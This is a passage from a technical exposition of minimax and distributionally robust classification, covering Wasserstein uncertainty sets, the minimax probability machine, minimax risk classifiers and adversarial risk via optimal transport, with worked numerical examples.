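The rule's worst-case total error is therefore at most $0.2+0.4=0.6$. This equals the shared mass of the pair, so the rule and the pair are both optimal by weak duality. The Lipschitz formula gives the same total. On the training data, the rule makes no error on class 1 and errs on class 2 with probability $0.4/2=0.2$. Its steepest change is 0.2 per unit of distance and the radii add up to 2, so the total is $0.2+2\times0.2=0.6$.

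Why do two different pairs solve the same problem? The matching program makes this clear. The cheapest way to create overlap is to match the example at $-2$ with the one at 1, over a distance of 3. This uses up all of the probability of 0.5 at 1 and costs 1.5. The remaining 0.5 of the budget buys a match of 0.1 with the example at 3. These amounts are fixed, but it does not matter which class does the travelling, as long as each stays within its own radius. If class 1 sends $t$ to the point 3, it can afford to send $s=(1-5t)/3$ to the point 1, and the least favourable pair is

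$$(1-s-t,\;s,\;t)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.6-s-t,\;s,\;0.4+t),\qquad 0\le t\le0.1.$$

The exact pair has $t=0$ and the published pair has $t=0.03$, after rounding. Every member of the family has a tie at the point 1, where both classes have probability $s$.

Every decision at 1 is equally good against any of these pairs, but only one minimizes the worst-case error over the full uncertainty sets. The rule that gives the three examples their own labels has $\pi=(1,0,0)$. Probability mass from class 1 then has to move only 3 units to reach a point where the rule misclassifies it, as does mass from the nearer half of class 2. Each class can move 1/3 of its mass that far, which gives a total error of 2/3. Every other deterministic rule is worse. If the rule instead chooses class 1 with probability 0.4 at the middle point, that probability falls linearly from 1 to 0 along the line, so moving mass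 between $-2$ and either of the other points adds the same error per unit of distance.

### How the error grows with the radius

The same example gives the whole curve of minimax error against radius. Let both radii be equal, with sum $T$, and find the best rule for each Lipschitz constant $L$. The rule should have $\pi(-2)=1$, since lowering this value adds as much to the class 1 error as it could possibly save on class 2. From there it should fall as fast as $L$ allows:

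$$\pi(1)=\max\{0,\,1-3L\},\qquad\pi(3)=\max\{0,\,1-5L\}.$$

The ordinary error is the average of these two values. It is $1-4L$ up to $L=\tfrac15$, then $(1-3L)/2$ up to $L=\tfrac13$, and zero beyond. After we add the penalty $TL$, the total consists of straight pieces in $L$, so its minimum lies at one of the corners $L=0$, $\tfrac15$ or $\tfrac13$. The values there are 1, $0.2+0.2T$ and $T/3$, and therefore

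$$\text{minimax total error}=\min\big\{T/3,\;\;0.2+0.2T,\;\;1\big\}.$$

| Sum of the radii | Minimax total error | Rule at $-2$, 1, 3 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | $T/3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 to 4 | $0.2+0.2T$ | 1, 0.4, 0 | 1/5 |
| above 4 | 1 | any constant | 0 |

The slope on each stretch is the error added per unit of transport, and it equals one over a distance. At first, a unit of transport moves a probability of 1/3 across the gap of 3 between $-2$ and 1, and so adds 1/3 to the error. The class 2 mass at 1 runs out at $T=1.5$. After that, transport has to cross the gap of 5 between $-2$ and 3, so a unit adds only 1/5. More generally, for very small radii the slope is one over the shortest distance between examples of opposite classes. A single mislabelled example in the middle of the wrong class can make this initial slope very high, but only until its small share of the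 probability is used up.

At $T=4$ the balls meet. The Wasserstein distance between the empirical distributions is $\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times5=4$, and with both radii equal to 2, their equal mixture $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ belongs to both balls. If both classes can follow this distribution, no rule beats a coin toss. Increasing the radii further does not change the minimax error, so the dual multiplier drops to zero.

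The rule changes only at $T=1.5$ and $T=4$, and randomisation matters only between these two values. Radii of 1 and 1.5 per class therefore give the same classifier on these points, although the guaranteed total error rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With small radii, the minimax rule assigns each training point its own label.

Xie and colleagues also move the middle example from 1 to 2 and keep both radii at 1. They report that the optimal rule then chooses class 1 there with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, because the example lies further from class 1. That rule is optimal, but other rules are too. The gaps are now 4 and 5, so the first segment of the curve has slope 1/4 and ends when the match with the middle example is complete, at $T=4\times0.5=2$, which is the sum of the two radii. At this corner the dual variable can take any value between 1/5 and 1/4, and choosing class 1 at the middle example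 with any probability between 0 and 0.2 gives the minimax total error of 0.5. The rule that repeats the training labels is therefore also minimax.

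## Uncertainty sets defined by means, covariances and other averages

The linear program for Wasserstein balls grows with the square of the sample size. Other uncertainty sets contain every distribution that matches a short list of averages, such as the mean and variance of each feature, so their programs can be much smaller.

### The minimax probability machine

*A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the designer knows only each class's mean $m_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ (the variances of the features and how they vary together). Its *minimax probability machine* considers only linear rules, which choose class 1 when a weighted sum of the features, $a^\top x$, exceeds a threshold $b$. It chooses the linear rule that minimises the larger of the two classes' worst-case errors.

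For a fixed rule, only the score $z=a^\top x$ matters. Suppose that the score of class 2 has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the threshold lies $d$ standard deviations above the mean. To bound the probability that the score reaches the threshold, take the quadratic

$$q(z)=\left(\frac{z-m+s/d}{ds+s/d}\right)^2.$$

The quadratic $q$ is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever $z\ge m+ds$, so the probability of an error is at most the average of $q$. That average depends only on the mean and variance, and it equals $1/(1+d^2)$. The resulting bound is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, and the proof is again weak duality, with $q$ as the dual variable.

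The bound is exact only if all the probability lies where $q$ equals the error count. They are equal only at $m+ds$, where both are 1, and at $m-s/d$, where both are 0. A distribution with probability $1/(1+d^2)$ on the first point and the rest on the second has the required mean and variance, so no better bound exists.

Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, prove the same formula in several dimensions for the probability of any convex region. Here $d$ is the *Mahalanobis distance* from the mean to the region, the smallest value of $\sqrt{(x-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}$ over points $x$ in the region. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. They also show that, in several dimensions, computing the exact bound is NP-hard if third moments are included or the features must be nonnegative, which gives a designer a reason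 to use only means and covariances.

Both worst-case errors are at most $1/(1+\kappa^2)$ if the threshold is at least $\kappa$ standard deviations from each class's mean score:

$$a^\top m_1-b\ge\kappa\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1a},\qquad b-a^\top m_2\ge\kappa\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_2a}.$$

Adding the two inequalities eliminates $b$. Rescaling $a$ and $b$ together doesn't change the rule, so we can fix $a^\top(m_1-m_2)=1$, and the largest possible $\kappa$ comes from

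$$\frac1{\kappa^*}=\min_a\;\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_2a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top(m_1-m_2)=1.$$

Each square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on $a$, so this is a *second-order cone program*, a convex program built from linear functions and lengths of vectors. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate in *Minimax Probability Machine* that solving it takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine. They also obtain curved boundaries by applying the method to transformed features.

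*A Unified Robust Classification Model* (2012) describes the dual geometrically. An ellipsoid around each mean contains all points within Mahalanobis distance $\kappa$. As $\kappa$ grows, the ellipsoids first touch at $\kappa^*$, and the best boundary passes between them where they touch.

In practice the means and covariances are estimates, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those estimates. The 2002 paper accounts for estimation error with a simple change to the input data.

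### An example in one dimension

Let class 1 have mean $-2$, class 2 have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The best threshold is 0, two standard deviations from each mean, so the worst-case error is $1/(1+4)=0.20$ per class and 0.40 in total. If both classes are Gaussian, the error of the same rule is only 0.023 per class.

The Gaussian assumption changes only the predicted error. Lanckriet and colleagues note that it leads to the same boundary in every dimension, because both errors fall as $\kappa$ grows.

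*Training Effective Node Classifiers for Cascade Classification* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) lists the corresponding bounds for classes with a more regular shape. These bounds let us split the gap into parts. The last column gives a distribution of class 1 that attains each bound, at least in the limit.

| Shape of each class | Worst-case error per class | Worst distribution of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
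| Any | 0.200 | 0.8 at $-2.5$, 0.2 at 0 |
| Symmetric | 0.125 | 1/8 at $-4$, 3/4 at $-2$, 1/8 at 0 |
| Symmetric with one peak | 0.056 | 2/3 at $-2$, 1/3 spread evenly from $-5$ to 1 |
| Gaussian | 0.023 | the Gaussian itself |

Assuming symmetry removes a little over two fifths of the gap, because each outlier towards the other class must then be matched by one on the opposite side of the mean, which takes up some of the allowed variance. Also assuming a single peak removes nearly as much, because it rules out a separate cluster of outliers at the threshold. The Gaussian's thin tails account for the rest.

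*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* reports the criticism that only pathological distributions attain Chebyshev's bound, and that they rely on an unbounded range of values. The second part does not apply here, because the worst distribution lies between $-2.5$ and 0, well within the range of ordinary data. It is still implausible because it consists of two spikes, one exactly at the threshold.

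Symmetry can make one class's covariance irrelevant. A face detector may run twenty classifiers in a row, each of which must pass 99.7% of faces but may pass half of the non-faces it receives. The whole chain then passes about 94% of faces and about one non-face in a million. If the non-faces' scores are distributed symmetrically, any threshold at or above their mean rejects at least half of them, whatever their variance. The best weights are then $a=\Sigma_1^{-1}(m_1-m_2)$, where class 1 is the faces.

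### What randomisation adds

The minimax probability machine considers only deterministic linear rules, and this restriction doubles the worst-case error. In the example, the worst distribution for class 1 puts mass 0.8 on $-2.5$ and 0.2 on 0, and the worst distribution for class 2 is its mirror image. Both put mass 0.2 on 0, so their Bayes error is 0.20, half of the linear rule's worst-case total of 0.40.

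A randomised rule achieves a worst-case total error of 0.20. Its probability of choosing class 2 rises linearly from 0 at $x=-1.25$ to 1 at $x=1.25$. This probability never exceeds $0.08(x+2.5)^2$, whose average under any permitted class 1 distribution is $0.08\times(1+0.25)=0.10$. The class 1 error is therefore at most 0.10, and by symmetry so is the class 2 error. The total error is then at most 0.20, so the rule is minimax and the pair of two-spike distributions is least favourable.

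No deterministic rule has a worst-case risk below 0.40 here, because wherever the rule switches labels, each class's distribution can have its spike just on the wrong side.

The factor is the same for any means and covariances. Each class can have mass $1/(1+\kappa^{*2})$ at the point where the ellipsoids touch, and a rule that changes gradually along $a$ achieves that total error.

### Averages over features and labels together

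*Minimax risk classifiers* generalise the list of averages and allow randomised rules from the start. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, introduced them for finite feature spaces, and Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, extended them to continuous features. The uncertainty set contains joint distributions $p(x,y)$ of features and labels:

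$$\mathcal{U}=\big\{p:\ |\mathbb{E}_p[\Phi_i(x,y)]-\tau_i|\le\lambda_i\ \text{ for }i=1,\dots,r\big\}.$$

The designer chooses the functions $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_r$ to average. $\tau_i$ is the average of $\Phi_i$ in the training data, and $\lambda_i$ is a margin for the error in that estimate. For two equally common classes, the risk is the average error, which is half of the total.

Usually each $\Phi_i$ is a function of the features multiplied by an indicator for one class, which is 1 for items of that class and 0 for others. The average of $\Phi_i$ is the class's frequency times the function's average within the class. If $x$ times the indicator for class 2 averages 1, class 2 might make up half of all items, with a mean $x$ of 2, or a quarter, with a mean of 4. To distinguish these cases, the designer must also include the indicator itself, whose average is the class frequency.

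When the uncertainty set fixes all class frequencies exactly, it splits into a separate set for each class, as in the minimax probability machine. Otherwise, the harder class may also be more common in the worst case.

Exact averages of 1, $x$ and $x^2$ in each of two equally common classes reproduce the one-dimensional example, with a minimax risk of 0.10.

Mazuelas and colleagues give a formula for margins that make the set contain the true distribution with a chosen probability $1-\delta$. For $D$ functions of the features, all between $-1$ and 1, and $M$ classes, $\lambda_i=\sqrt{2\log(2DM/\delta)/n}$ is enough. With 500 functions, two classes, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.046. A common choice in practice is the standard error of each average, which is about 0.01 or less here. It gives a smaller set and usually a better classifier, but no firm guarantee that the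 set contains the true distribution.

### The dual problem

Write $h(y|x)$ for the probability that the rule gives label $y$ to $x$. Choose any coefficients $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_r$ and call $f_y(x)=\sum_i\mu_i\Phi_i(x,y)$ the *score* of label $y$ at $x$. For every $p$ in the uncertainty set,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[1-h(y|x)]=1-\mathbb{E}_p[f_y(x)]+\mathbb{E}_p[f_y(x)-h(y|x)]\;\le\;1-\tau^\top\mu+\lambda^\top|\mu|+\max_{x,y}\{f_y(x)-h(y|x)\}.$$

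The average score differs from its training value $\tau^\top\mu$ by at most $\lambda^\top|\mu|=\sum_i\lambda_i|\mu_i|$, and an average is at most the maximum of the values being averaged. The right-hand side no longer contains $p$.

Next, choose the rule to make the last term small. That term is at most $\nu$ exactly when $h(y|x)\ge f_y(x)-\nu$ for every label and every $x$. Since the probabilities at $x$ add up to 1, such a rule exists if and only if the positive parts of these lower bounds add up to at most 1. Equivalently, for every non-empty set $C$ of labels, $\sum_{y\in C}f_y(x)-|C|\nu\le1$. The smallest $\nu$ that satisfies all these conditions is

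$$\varphi(\mu)=\max_{x,\,C}\frac{\sum_{y\in C}f_y(x)-1}{|C|},$$

and the learning problem becomes

$$\min_\mu\;1-\tau^\top\mu+\varphi(\mu)+\lambda^\top|\mu|.$$

Here $\tau^\top\mu$ is the average score of the correct label in the training data, and $\varphi(\mu)$ is the amount we must subtract from the scores to make them lower bounds for probabilities. The last term accounts for errors in the estimated averages. If $\mu^*$ is the solution and we use it to compute the scores $f_y(x)$, any rule with $h(y|x)\ge f_y(x)-\varphi(\mu^*)$ is minimax.

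For three labels with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 at some $x$, the ratio is largest for the first two labels, at $(1.6-1)/2=0.3$. If no other $x$ gives a larger ratio, $\varphi=0.3$ and the rule chooses the labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

The value of this problem is the minimax risk. With finitely many feature values, finding the worst $p$ for a fixed rule is a linear program, so by strong duality the best bound over $\mu$ equals the rule's worst-case risk. The problem also minimises over the rule, and the order of the two minimisations doesn't matter. For continuous features, Mazuelas and colleagues prove strong duality under mild conditions, for example that some distribution satisfies every constraint strictly.

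The linear program also has its own dual, which leads back to least favourable distributions. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2023), in *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions*, write it with a weight $\alpha(x,C)$ for each point $x$ and set of labels $C$:

$$\text{maximise }\sum_{x,C}\alpha(x,C)\Big(1-\frac1{|C|}\Big),$$

where the weights are nonnegative, add up to 1 and satisfy the constraints on the averages. We can read $\alpha(x,C)$ as the probability of an item at $x$ whose label is equally likely to be any member of $C$. Nobody can guess such a label with an error below $1-1/|C|$. Every joint distribution splits into pieces of this kind, with nested label sets at each point, so that the objective equals its Bayes error. The program therefore finds the largest Bayes error in the uncertainty set.

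In the one-dimensional example, the weights are 0.4 on $-2.5$ with class 1 alone, 0.4 on 2.5 with class 2 alone, and 0.2 on 0 with both classes, so the value is $0.2\times\tfrac12=0.10$. The scores are $f_1(x)=1-0.08(x+2.5)^2$ and $f_2(x)=1-0.08(x-2.5)^2$. Neither score exceeds 1, nor does their sum, so $\varphi=0$. The correct label's score averages 0.9, which gives the same value.

A designer who needs fixed labels can choose the label with the highest score. The error probability is then at most twice that of the randomised rule, because whenever the highest-scoring label is wrong, the randomised rule gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. In the one-dimensional example, this choice gives the threshold rule at 0, whose worst-case risk of 0.20 is twice that of the randomised rule.

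### Why few coefficients survive

The penalty $\lambda^\top|\mu|$ has a kink at zero in each coefficient. It increases at rate $\lambda_i$ as soon as $\mu_i$ moves away from zero, so $\mu_i$ stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the rest of the objective faster. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it would leave many small nonzero coefficients.

The coefficient $\mu_i$ is a dual weight for the constraint on the $i$-th average. If that average lies strictly inside its interval under a least favourable distribution, the constraint is slack and $\mu_i$ is zero, as for the third constraint in the café example. Averages that the data determine poorly have wide intervals, and their coefficients tend to become zero first.

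### Solving the problem with many examples, features and classes

The maximum in $\varphi$ runs over the whole feature space. Mazuelas and colleagues replace it with a maximum over the training points and prove that the resulting error shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of points, but the constants are too large for the bound to be useful. For two classes, 1,000 averages and 10,000 points, the correction in their theorem exceeds 16, while an error probability cannot exceed 1. The support for using only the training points therefore comes from their experiments, where quite small sets of points were enough.

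Farnia and Tse use a smaller uncertainty set, in which the features must follow their empirical distribution exactly. The maximum over points in $\varphi$ then becomes an average over the training examples, which, unlike the maximum, suits stochastic methods that process a few examples at a time. But with continuous features this set never contains the true distribution, so its minimax value is not a bound on the true error.

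For the larger set, the learning problem is a linear program with $2r+1$ variables and one constraint for each pair of a training point and a non-empty set of labels. With 70,000 images in ten classes, there are about 72 million constraints. With 100 classes, a single image adds about $10^{30}$ constraints.

Bondugula and colleagues start with constraints on a few of the averages and solve the resulting small program for a least favourable distribution. They then check this distribution against the averages they left out, add the constraints it violates most, and drop those with slack. Each round gives a valid minimax risk for the averages in use, and this risk never rises between rounds.

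*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* selects constraints in the same way. Its algorithm looks for the training points and label sets whose constraints the current coefficients violate most. The best label set of a given size consists of the labels with the highest scores, so the algorithm can sort the scores and add labels until the ratio in $\varphi$ stops growing, without trying every set. The computation per point therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of classes.

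Adding averages lowers the value because it shrinks the uncertainty set, while adding points and label sets raises it because the worst case is then taken over more options. If the largest remaining violations are $\epsilon_1$ for the points and label sets and $\epsilon_2$ for the averages, the computed value lies between $R^*-\epsilon_1$ and $R^*+\epsilon_2\sum_i|\mu_i^*|$, where $R^*$ is the value of the full program. An algorithm that stops early can therefore return a risk slightly below $R^*$.

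The table compares running times with those of the faster of two earlier methods, the full linear program and a subgradient method that improves the coefficients in many small steps. A dash means neither earlier method found a solution within the time and memory limits.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Classes | Earlier method | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulsar | 17,898 | 8 | 2 | 70 seconds | 7 seconds |
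| yearbook | 37,921 | 512 | 2 | 5.5 minutes | 38 seconds |
| rcv1 | 20,242 | 47,236 | 2 | 5.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| news20 | 19,996 | 1,355,191 | 2 | – | 39 hours |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 512 | 10 | 50 hours | 42 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 512 | 100 | – | 27 hours |

On problems where the full program finished, the new algorithm's value was within 0.002 of the full program's. The paper reports a speed-up of around 100 times with many classes, but the largest ratio in its tabulated times is 72, on MNIST. Problems with very many features are still slow to solve. On rcv1, a support vector machine trained by similar methods took about four minutes.

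### Comparison with balls around the data

A Wasserstein ball requires a distance and a radius, while an uncertainty set defined by averages requires a list of functions and a margin for each. The margins shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples, so halving them takes four times as many examples. The guarantees that Mazuelas and colleagues cite for Wasserstein balls improve only like $n^{-1/d}$ with $d$ features, so with ten features, halving the uncertainty takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

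However, a fixed list of averages leaves uncertainty that no amount of data removes. In the one-dimensional example, the minimax risk stays at 0.10 even if the designer knows the means and variances exactly, while the Bayes error of the two Gaussians is 0.023 per item. Shrinking a ball can close this gap, but an uncertainty set defined by averages needs a longer list. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that with a suitable growing collection of random features, the classifier's error tends to the Bayes error.

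The two kinds of set also differ in which distributions they wrongly include. The two-spike distribution has the right mean and variance, so a set that fixes only those always includes it. Its Wasserstein distance from the Gaussian is about 0.65, so a ball around the Gaussian needs at least that radius to include it. A ball that large also allows the whole class to shift by 0.65 towards the other class. With balls of that size around both Gaussians, the minimax total error is above 0.5, compared with 0.20 for the sets with fixed means and variances.

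Outliers show the opposite pattern. If 1% of class 1 moves 20 units away, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.2, but the variance rises from 1 to about 5, so a set with a fixed variance excludes this distribution.

Bounded features largely avoid the problem. If every $\Phi_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1, replacing 1% of the items with arbitrary ones changes each average by at most 0.02. Adding 0.02 to each margin therefore covers 1% contamination.

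## Bounded adversarial perturbations as a least favourable pair

The uncertainty sets so far limit how much a class may change as a whole. An attacker can instead change every item slightly, for example by altering each pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. To model this, we limit how far each item may move. The search for a least favourable pair then becomes a problem of matching items in one class with items in the other.

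### Adversarial risk

Suppose that an attacker knows the rule, the item and its class, and can move the item's features by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ before the classifier sees them. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance, not a fraction of outliers.) The *adversarial risk* of a rule is its error when the attacker always makes the most damaging move. As a total error, it is

$$R_\varepsilon(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\Big[\max_{c(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\{1-\pi(x')\}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{P_2}\Big[\max_{c(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\pi(x')\Big].$$

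In this definition an item keeps its label wherever the attacker moves it, so even a perfect rule can have a positive adversarial risk. For example, if an item belongs to class 2 exactly when $x>0$, the attacker can push items near zero across the boundary. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, also describes a definition that compares the rule's answer with the true label at the new position, under which the perfect rule has no risk. Keeping the old label makes sense for perturbations too small to change what an item is, but less sense once $\varepsilon$ is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into a 7.

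### A limit on every move instead of the average

The matching uncertainty set uses the *order-infinity Wasserstein distance* $W_\infty(P,Q)$, the smallest distance $\delta$ for which some transport plan from $Q$ to $P$ moves no mass further than $\delta$. For a fixed rule, the worst-case risk over the $W_\infty$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P_1$ and $P_2$ equals the adversarial risk. If the attacker moves each item to its worst position within reach, the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Conversely, every distribution in the ball comes from moves of at most $\varepsilon$, so none can give a higher risk. Pydi proves this equality for any rule with fixed labels and measurable regions.

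The order-1 balls around the training data limit only the average distance that items move. An order-infinity ball limits the distance for each item, so moving one item less does not allow another to move further. Since an average never exceeds a maximum, the order-infinity ball lies inside the order-1 ball of the same radius. A guarantee for the order-1 ball therefore also covers the attack, though it may be far too pessimistic.

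The two balls also serve different purposes when their centre is an empirical distribution. If the true distribution has unbounded support, some of its mass lies further than any fixed $\varepsilon$ from every training point, so, as Pydi notes, no order-infinity ball around the training data contains the true distribution. Such a ball models an attack on the items in the dataset but doesn't cover the difference between the dataset and the population.

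### The matching formula

Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog, in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), and Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the same formula for the smallest adversarial risk of any classifier:

$$\min_\pi R_\varepsilon(\pi)=\max_\gamma\;\gamma\big(c(x_1,x_2)\le2\varepsilon\big).$$

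Here $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions of a class 1 point $x_1$ and a class 2 point $x_2$ whose marginals are the two class-conditional distributions. The right side is the largest amount of probability that we can pair up across the classes with paired points at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the shared mass.

One direction is easy. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can move both to a common point $z$. The rule then misclassifies the first point with probability $1-\pi(z)$ and the second with probability $\pi(z)$, which sum to 1. Therefore, for any rule, every matched pair contributes at least its full probability to the total error.

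For the other direction, choose a set $A$ of class 1 points to protect. Label everything within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ as class 1 and everything else as class 2. The rule is then always right on the items in $A$, and it can err on a class 2 item only if that item lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$. Write $A^{2\varepsilon}$ for the set of such points. The total error is at most

$$1-P_1(A)+P_2(A^{2\varepsilon}).$$

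By a theorem of Volker Strassen, the smallest value of this expression over all $A$ equals the largest matching. Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for finitely many equally weighted points, this is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. The largest number of pairs with no point in common equals the smallest number of points needed to include at least one from every possible pair, and a good rule accepts errors on exactly those points.

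This rule assigns each input a fixed label, so with two classes randomisation gains nothing against bounded perturbations. Randomisation can help when the budget limits only the average perturbation, as the three-point Wasserstein example showed.

Bhagoji and colleagues compute the bound for a dataset by calculating the distance between every pair of items from opposite classes, forbidding matches between items more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and running a standard assignment algorithm. Pydi shows that the same matching works for classes that are not equally common if each class's total mass is its share of all items. The matched mass is then the overall error rate.

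### Six points worked in full

Let class 1 have examples at 0, 1 and 4, and class 2 at 1.5, 2.2 and 6, and let $\varepsilon=0.75$. Two examples from different classes can form a pair if they are at most $2\varepsilon=1.5$ apart, so the possible pairs are 0 with 1.5, 1 with 1.5, and 1 with 2.2. If we match the closest pair first, 1 with 1.5, we can't match any others, because 0 and 2.2 are too far apart. Matching 0 with 1.5 and 1 with 2.2 gives two pairs, which is the most possible because 4 and 6 are too far from every example in the other class.

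Each example has a third of its class's probability, so every classifier has an adversarial total error of at least 2/3, which means that it misclassifies at least 2 of the 6 examples under perturbation.

Every possible pair includes the point 1 or the point 1.5, so we accept errors on both under attack. One rule that reaches the bound chooses class 1 below 1.1, class 2 from 1.1 to 3.1, class 1 from 3.1 to 5, and class 2 above 5. The attacker can push 1 above 1.1 and 1.5 below it. But the attacker can move 0 only as far as 0.75 and 2.2 only within 1.45 to 2.95, and can't move 4 or 6 across a boundary either. Without an attack, the rule labels all six examples correctly.

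The matching also gives the least favourable distributions. Moving each matched pair to its midpoint sends 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, and 1 and 2.2 to 1.6, while 4 and 6 stay where they are. No point moves further than 0.75. Both classes then have probability 1/3 on each of 0.75 and 1.6, with the remaining 1/3 on 4 for class 1 and on 6 for class 2. The two distributions share a mass of 2/3, which equals the rule's adversarial risk, so by weak duality the rule and this pair of distributions are both optimal.

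As $\varepsilon$ grows, the minimum jumps whenever the largest matching gains a pair:

| Attack size $\varepsilon$ | A largest matching | Smallest total error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | none | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 with 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 with 1.5, 1 with 2.2 | 2/3 |
| 1 or more | also 4 with 6 | 1 |

Each range includes its lower end. At $\varepsilon=1$ every example has a partner, and no rule does better than guessing. In general this happens when $W_\infty(P_1,P_2)\le2\varepsilon$.

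With order-1 balls of radius 0.75, the minimax total error on the same six points is 0.97. Matching the closest pair, 1 and 1.5, uses little of the budget, which leaves enough for most of the longer moves that the attacker can't make under bounded perturbations.

### One pair for every weighting of the errors

The midpoint construction works for any two distributions. Pydi proves that the mass of the largest matching equals the largest mass shared by two distributions, one from each order-infinity Wasserstein ball, and that some pair attains this maximum.

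In ordinary $d$-dimensional space, a stronger result follows from Huber and Strassen's theorem on capacities. The largest probability that a member of the ball around $P$ gives to a region $A$ is $v(A)=P(A^\varepsilon)$, the probability of starting within reach of $A$. A point within reach of $A\cup B$ is within reach of $A$ or of $B$, and a point within reach of $A\cap B$ is within reach of both. Hence

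$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le P(A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon)+P(A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon)=v(A)+v(B),$$

so $v$ is 2-alternating. Moreover, the ball contains every distribution that $v$ bounds. Order-infinity balls therefore belong with contamination and total variation sets: a single pair is least favourable for every weighting of the two errors. Pydi uses the capacities to extend the least favourable pair to classes of unequal frequency.

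### Conditions on the space

The formula requires any two points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other to have a common point within $\varepsilon$ of both. The midpoint is such a point in any normed space, but not every metric space has one. If features must be whole numbers and $\varepsilon=1.5$, the points 0 and 3 are exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart, but an attacker can move 0 only to $-1$ or 1 and 3 only to 2 or 4. The formula would give a total error of 1, although a rule with no error exists. Pydi assumes that midpoints exist for the least favourable pair, but not in the theorem that states the formula, where the assumption is also required. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by matching points whose neighbourhoods overlap, without referring to $2\varepsilon$. They assume a complete, separable metric space and closed, non-empty neighbourhoods that do not suddenly expand when their centre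 moves slightly. Under these conditions some classifier attains the minimum.

Adversarial risk may also not be well defined. Distributions usually assign probabilities only to Borel sets, and Pydi shows that the set of points from which an attacker can reach a region need not be Borel, even if the region is. Extending each distribution to a slightly larger collection of sets solves this problem, which never arises for finite datasets.

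### How an attack changes the best rule

For some continuous classes we can guess the best matching. If two normal classes have means $-1$ and $1$ and variance 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker can shift all of class 1 to the right by 0.5 and all of class 2 to the left by 0.5. The shifted distributions share a mass of 0.617, which equals the adversarial risk of the threshold at 0, so this threshold remains the best rule. Its total error without an attack is 0.317.

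It is tempting to use an ordinary Wasserstein distance instead of the matching. By Markov's inequality, the unmatched probability is at most $(W_p(P_1,P_2)/2\varepsilon)^p$, which gives

$$\min_\pi R_\varepsilon(\pi)\ge1-\left(\frac{W_p(P_1,P_2)}{2\varepsilon}\right)^p.$$

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* describes such bounds as often too loose to use. For the two normals, $W_p$ is 2 for every $p$, so the bound doesn't rise above zero until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, by which point the true minimum is 1.

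The best threshold can also move. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviation 2 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. Without an attack, the best rule chooses class 1 when $|x|>1.36$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, Pydi's solution raises this threshold to 2.35, with a total error of 0.91. Keeping the threshold at 1.36 would give a total error of 1.04, which is worse than a constant rule.

With many features, an attack can make some of them useless. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two normal classes with opposite means and the same covariance matrix, and show that a linear rule is optimal. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker may change each by up to $\varepsilon$, every feature whose mean is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value drops out of the best rule. For example, if one feature has means $-1$ and 1 in the two classes, a hundred others have means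 $-0.2$ and 0.2, and $\varepsilon=0.2$, then the best rule uses only the first feature.

| Rule | Error per class, no attack | Error per class, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (all 101 features) | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Best under attack (the strong feature only) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The hundred weak features carry most of the information, but the attacker can erase all of it. The designer has to choose between accuracy on ordinary items and accuracy under attack, even when both distributions are known exactly.

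### More than two classes

Pairs of points are no longer enough with three or more classes, because several examples may be able to meet at one point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…*, solve this case for finite datasets. Let $p_v$ be the share of example $v$ in the data and $q_v$ the probability that the rule labels it correctly under the worst attack. The best accuracy is the value of

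$$\text{maximise }\sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in S}q_v\le1\;\text{ for every conflict set }S,\qquad q_v\ge0.$$

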